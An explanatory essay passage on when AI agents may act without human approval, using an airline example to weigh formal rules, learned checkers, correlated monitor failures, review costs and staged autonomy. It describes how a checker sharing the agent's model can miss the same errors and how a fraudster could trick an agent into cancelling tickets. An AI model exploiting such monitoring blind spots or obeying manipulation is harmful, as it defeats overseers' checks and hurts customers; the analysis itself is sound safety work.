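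Combining formal rules with a learned checker can get close to the threshold in the middle row. If the rules stopped 74% of dangerous actions and the checker missed a quarter of the rest, 6.5% would get through, slightly more than the 5% allowed. This estimate is optimistic because Hong and colleagues counted requirements, and the most frequent or most harmful mistakes may violate requirements that software can't enforce.

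### When the agent and the module make the same mistake

Even a well-tested module can catch fewer of the agent's errors than its test results suggest if it tends to fail in the same situations as the agent. Suppose the airline's agent meets 1,000 situations in which the wrong action would be harmful, and it takes that action in 100 of them. A checker that missed 10% of the dangers in a test of all 1,000 situations would let through about ten of those 100 errors if its misses were unrelated to the agent's, but it could let through all 100 if they were in the same situations.

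That holds only if the checker's mistakes are independent of the agent's. If both come from the same language model, they may make the same mistakes. If 60 of the checker's 100 misses are in situations that the agent also gets wrong, 60 harmful actions get through, and the checker's miss rate on the actions it has to judge is 60%. A buyer should therefore ask for the module's miss rate on dangerous actions that this particular agent attempted. Anthropic's 17% figure for Claude Code's classifier is of this kind, because it comes from actions Claude had really tried to take.

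Formal rules avoid a language model's misunderstandings, but they may still rely on the same information. In the experiment by Hong and colleagues, the software allowed a cancellation only if the agent supplied a customer number that matched the one on the ticket. If a fraudster tricked the agent into treating him as the ticket holder, the agent could supply the right number and the software would allow the cancellation. An airline should take the number from the customer's login, which the agent can't change. If the booking system wrongly shows that the plane is still at the gate, both the agent and the rule will be wrong.

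A second module helps most when it uses different information from the first, but modules that protect against different dangers don't back each other up. Kim and colleagues point out that a filter that keeps a robot's arm from hitting people can't detect when handing someone a knife would be dangerous. A language model that checks the robot's plans might detect that danger, but it is too slow to prevent a collision.

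Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can cover everything because some information arrives later. In their example, a caregiver sends a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 in a care home. One layer can check beforehand whether the plan respects rest hours and privacy. Only a check at the time of the visit can detect that staff have closed Room 15 for a clinical procedure, and only a check while the robot is moving can keep it from bumping into someone.

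All three layers have to work, so their failure rates can add up. If each layer works in 99% of runs, all three work in at least 97%, whether or not their failures are related. Bensalem and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to estimate such percentages well for agents whose surroundings keep changing, so for now their design shows which checks are needed but can't certify that a robot is safe.

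### The case against waiting

For some tasks, the safety modules already exist or would be easy to build. Trading firms have had hard limits for years, and the airline could enforce most of its rules with a few lines of code each. Under a general pause, an agent that can only change seat reservations would have to wait until someone works out how to check an agent that gives legal advice.

Hornby would largely agree. He recommends starting with personal productivity, then moving to internal office work and then to narrow sales and service agents. He warns only about work that is both complex and consequential. He considers agents in mailboxes fairly harmless because people can usually recover what they lose, though Summer Yue's experience suggests this may be too optimistic. Someone who wants a stricter rule can reply that a module is no use until a company installs it. Hong and colleagues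 were surprised that many of the test systems they examined left even basic rules to the model. This reply supports a duty to install existing modules rather than a duty to wait.

Waiting also has drawbacks, because people continue to do the work and they make mistakes too. Mitchell and colleagues themselves mention robots that could defuse bombs or remove poisons, and people will keep taking those risks until such robots are available. In Utah, patients may run out of medicine while they wait for a doctor to renew a prescription.

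For the airline, reviewing all one million actions at two minutes each would cost about €1.3 million a year at €40 an hour. If a dangerous action costs €10,000 on average, all 100 would cost €1 million, so full review would cost more than it could save. If the average is €1 million, they would cost €100 million, and full review would save far more than it costs, provided that the reviewers catch a reasonable share.

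People who favour waiting can object that this calculation leaves out who gains and who is harmed. The airline saves the wages, but its customers may bear much of the harm. If the airline had to compensate them in full, it would have a better reason to get the calculation right.

One objection to waiting is that developers need agents in operation to build the modules. DreamGuard's false alarm rate rose from 3.7% to as much as 29.4% on unfamiliar kinds of session. Developers would need data from real use to learn how it performs at the airline, and they can't collect that data unless agents are allowed to act.

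The airline can collect some of this data without letting the agent act. While an operator decides each case, the agent can record what it would have done, and the module can record what it would have blocked. But one operator makes only about 50,000 decisions in a working year. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, about five of those decisions would involve a dangerous action, and collecting the 60 dangerous cases needed to show a miss rate below 5% would take twelve years. Agents that took a million actions a year by themselves would produce 60 in about seven months, but if the module missed a quarter of them, there would be 15 real incidents.

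Neither side should rely on natural incidents, though. Kim and colleagues note that real-world data rarely contain catastrophic failures, so even years of operation would reveal little about the worst ones. Developers can instead create dangerous cases artificially. Hong and colleagues had a language model write 391 tasks in which a user tries to make the medical assistant break a rule, and ran 50 of them. Artificial cases may be easier or harder than real ones, so developers still need some real data, but a company can do much of the work before its agent handles a customer's booking.

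### Earning autonomy in stages

A third position lies between waiting and going ahead. More than 100 people from AI companies, universities, government institutes and civil society in 13 countries, including Summer Yue, contributed to recommendations published in July 2026 after a meeting in Singapore. The contributors accept that people can't approve every action in a long chain, and recommend human decisions at defined points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Under the recommendations, a developer can relax the approval requirements for an agent only as it proves reliable.

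This is closer to the proposal to wait than it sounds. The same recommendations include monitoring that doesn't rely on the agent's own reports, and controls that can pause, stop and reverse the agent's actions and that the agent can't tamper with. These are safety modules, and a company that followed the recommendations would need them before the first stage. The disagreement is mainly about whether an agent can start to act alone on some tasks while the modules for others are still missing.

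The recommendations set no minimum length for a record. If the airline accepts five harmful actions per million, its agents would have to complete about 600,000 actions without harm for it to be 95% confident that they stay within that limit. At a million actions a year, that takes about seven months. If it accepts only one harmful action in 20 million, the agents would need to complete 60 million without harm, which would take 60 years. A good record can justify autonomy for small mistakes, but for very expensive ones the airline needs a formal rule, a way to undo the action or a person who approves it.

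A record is also valid only for the conditions in which the agent earned it, as Yue's inbox showed. If the airline replaces the model every six months, it will never complete the seven-month record unless it can show that the old model's results still apply to the new one. Adewumi and colleagues would say that no record is long enough for a system that can change its own objectives, because its past behaviour would reveal little about what it will do next.

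Both approaches work better if the airline decides separately for each kind of action. It could let the agent cancel unflown tickets by itself once software checks the flight and the customer's login. An operator could approve refunds above a certain amount until the agent has a long enough record, and again whenever the model changes. She would keep approving offers of compensation for longer, because no rule can yet determine whether a customer has asked for one.
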